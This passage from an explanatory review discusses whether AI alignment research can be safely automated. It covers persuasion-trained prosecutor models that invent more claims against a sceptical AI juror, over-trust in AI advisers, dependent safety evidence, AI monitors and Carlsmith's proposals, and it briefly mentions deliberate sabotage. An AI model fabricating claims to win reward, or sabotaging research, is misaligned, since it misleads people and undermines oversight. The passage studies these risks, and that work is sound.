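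Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, had small models act as prosecutors in historical cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. Another AI model played the juror, and the prosecutors' reward depended on how much they raised its belief in the defendant's guilt. Against a sceptical juror, the prosecutors went from about one invented claim per case to more than six.

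As training continued, the prosecutors also became worse at recognising invented claims, even when the researchers asked about them outside the trial, so some of the inventions were closer to honest error than to lying. However, each version of the model spotted inventions from later in training more easily than earlier ones. A separate model without the same training might therefore catch errors that the trained model misses. The experiment rewarded only persuasion and correct formatting, so it probably exaggerates what happens when developers also reward accuracy.

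People's trust in a tool can make its errors even harder to catch. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an AI adviser that had been helpful earlier became more persuasive, even though it was wrong on half of the final questions. A helpful record did not make human advisers more persuasive. If research reviewers react the same way, they may trust an agent too much on tasks that nobody can check because it did well on tasks that could be checked.

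### Combining results that share an assumption

A safety assessment can also go wrong when every result in it is sound, if assessors treat dependent results as independent. Suppose a laboratory starts with even odds that its new model is safe. Its agents then produce ten results, each three times as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't. If the results are independent, the odds rise to 3^10, or 59,049 to 1, a probability above 99.99%. If they all rest on one shared assumption, so that the first result guarantees the other nine, they count as a single result and the odds are only 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

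Real evidence will usually fall somewhere in between. Let *q* be the probability that the shared assumption is wrong, and suppose that in that case an unsafe model would produce the same favourable results as a safe one. After *n* results,

odds of safety = 1 / (*q* + (1 − *q*)/3^*n*)

| Chance that the assumption is wrong | 3 results | 10 results | 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.4% | 99.998% | practically 100% |
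| 1% | 95.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 10% | 88.2% | 90.9% | 90.9% |

More research of the same kind soon stops helping, because the odds can never exceed 1/*q*, where *q* is the chance that the assumption is wrong. If *q* is 10%, another 90 results leave the probability at 90.9%. One more result of the same strength that doesn't depend on the assumption raises it to 96.8%. A laboratory whose agents are cheap to run should therefore spend more of its agents' time on different kinds of evidence and on testing the assumption.

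It can do this only for assumptions it has noticed. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that rely on the same theory of why AI assistants behave like humans. A careful reader could find that link, but others may be hidden in the agents' training or in methods that every researcher takes for granted. Comparing papers two at a time may not reveal these links, because a group of papers can depend on each other even if no two appear related.

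One possible remedy is to have an agent pick the few most important papers, but people would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest another, in which an agent writes a few new papers that capture the findings of a large body of research. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new papers alone, and the new papers would be scored on how well it did. People would have much less to read, but the score measures how well the new papers match the old ones, so a mistake shared by all the old papers could survive in the new ones.

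### How far tests and AI checkers can help

Many alignment tasks have clear tests. Chen and colleagues accept that automated research can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, and they chose ten failures whose repairs they could score with benchmarks set in advance. Such benchmarks address much of the worry about individual repairs, at least for failures that researchers already know how to measure.

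It doesn't help with failures that nobody has measured. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the failures of past generations to forecast which new ones will appear in the next. They also point out that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers would get far fewer attempts at studying those.

Another reply is that checking is often easier than producing, as Leike's 2022 proposal assumed, but this depends on the claim. Someone can show that a program has a security hole by breaking in, but to confirm that it has none, a reviewer has to rule out every possible attack. Similarly, one clear example can prove that a model behaves badly, but a conclusion that it is safe is harder to check because a reviewer has to rule out every way it could behave badly. AI agents may therefore be more useful for finding evidence of danger than for showing that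 there is none.

AI can also do some of the checking. In Chen's project, an AI monitor compared each method's short paper with its code and rejected the method if the two differed materially or if the paper left out an important detail. A person could make the same comparison, but not for 1,601 methods. The monitor is less useful for judging whether the benchmark measures the right thing, since it may share the researcher's mistaken assumption.

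Debate and similar methods break a hard judgement into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues see two problems with using them for safety assessments. Some of the smaller questions will still be hard, such as how relevant an experiment is to a new model. Someone also has to combine the answers, and current methods don't handle probabilities that depend on each other.

A small program can reliably check a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean, accepting it only if every step follows from the rules. If an AI writes such a proof, mathematicians can accept the result without trusting the AI or finding its argument persuasive. They still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it does.

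Most safety judgements can't be checked by formal proof because nobody can state them precisely enough. A proof might show that a piece of software records every command an agent runs. But to prove that a model will never deceive its users, researchers would first need a formal definition of deception and a description of every situation the model could face. They would then have to prove that a system of billions of learned numbers never meets that definition in any of those situations. Proof can make some parts of a safety assessment reliable, but people still have to judge whether those parts are enough.

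### Carlsmith's case for automating the work

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who later joined Anthropic, is more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), he argues that the effort has a real chance of success if laboratories meet certain conditions. His aim is an AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. It need not be superintelligent, so people can check its work more easily than they could check a superintelligent system's.

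Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a benchmark score. Other work resembles ordinary science, where people judge ideas by experiments or mathematics. He puts much of alignment research in this second group and expects people to evaluate it fairly well, as they have in physics and biology. Alignment researchers also have some advantages, since they can look inside a model and run experiments at computer speed. He worries most about conceptual research, such as developing threat models or overall safety strategies, where people have to reach a view by thinking and arguing before any test is available.

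His plan is to automate the experimental work first and use it to find better ways of judging conceptual work. Researchers could plant mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI help lets people find mistakes they had missed alone. They could also keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with the model's help.

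When people can't judge the work itself, Carlsmith would look at how it was produced. A detailed alibi, for example, is weaker evidence if the suspect is an exceptionally good liar. Similarly, reviewers can rely more on an agent's work if they know how the agent behaves as tasks get harder. If they can check physics problems only at the first two levels of difficulty, they can train a model on the first level and test it on the second. Success on the second gives them some reason to trust the model on the third, which they can't check.

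The case depends on laboratories finding good enough ways to evaluate the research and investing enough time, staff and computing power. Deliberate sabotage is a separate danger. Bowkis and colleagues set it aside, while Carlsmith says laboratories must either prevent it or find a way to work around it.

Like Bowkis and colleagues, Carlsmith thinks that a badly flawed safety assessment could leave no second chance, and wants better ways for people to judge work they can't evaluate alone. Carlsmith also accepts that combining the evidence into a safety assessment is partly conceptual work.

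Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that developing a trustworthy AI researcher will mostly take the kind of scientific experiments people already run. Bowkis and colleagues reply that even routine experiments involve many small judgements, such as which behaviours to look for and how to read a transcript. If those judgements are wrong in the same direction, a large body of careful experiments could support a false conclusion.

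Researchers also disagree about how far to trust success on checkable tasks. Bowkis and colleagues consider training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent could predict their results perfectly and still design bad tests. Carlsmith's method of testing on steadily harder tasks would reveal some of these failures, but not those that appear only on tasks too hard for people to check. Griffin adds that how far to trust this success may depend on how gradually models improve, because evidence from one model is a better guide to the next if the two are similar.

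Experiments could test some of this disagreement. Both sides propose giving people research problems that experts can judge but they can't judge alone, and measuring how much AI help improves their answers. Bowkis and colleagues would include problems in which several pieces of evidence depend on each other. If people with AI help could combine such evidence nearly as well as experts, Carlsmith's plan would look considerably safer. But the experiment needs experts who already know the answer, so it can't directly test how well people do on questions that are too hard for every expert.
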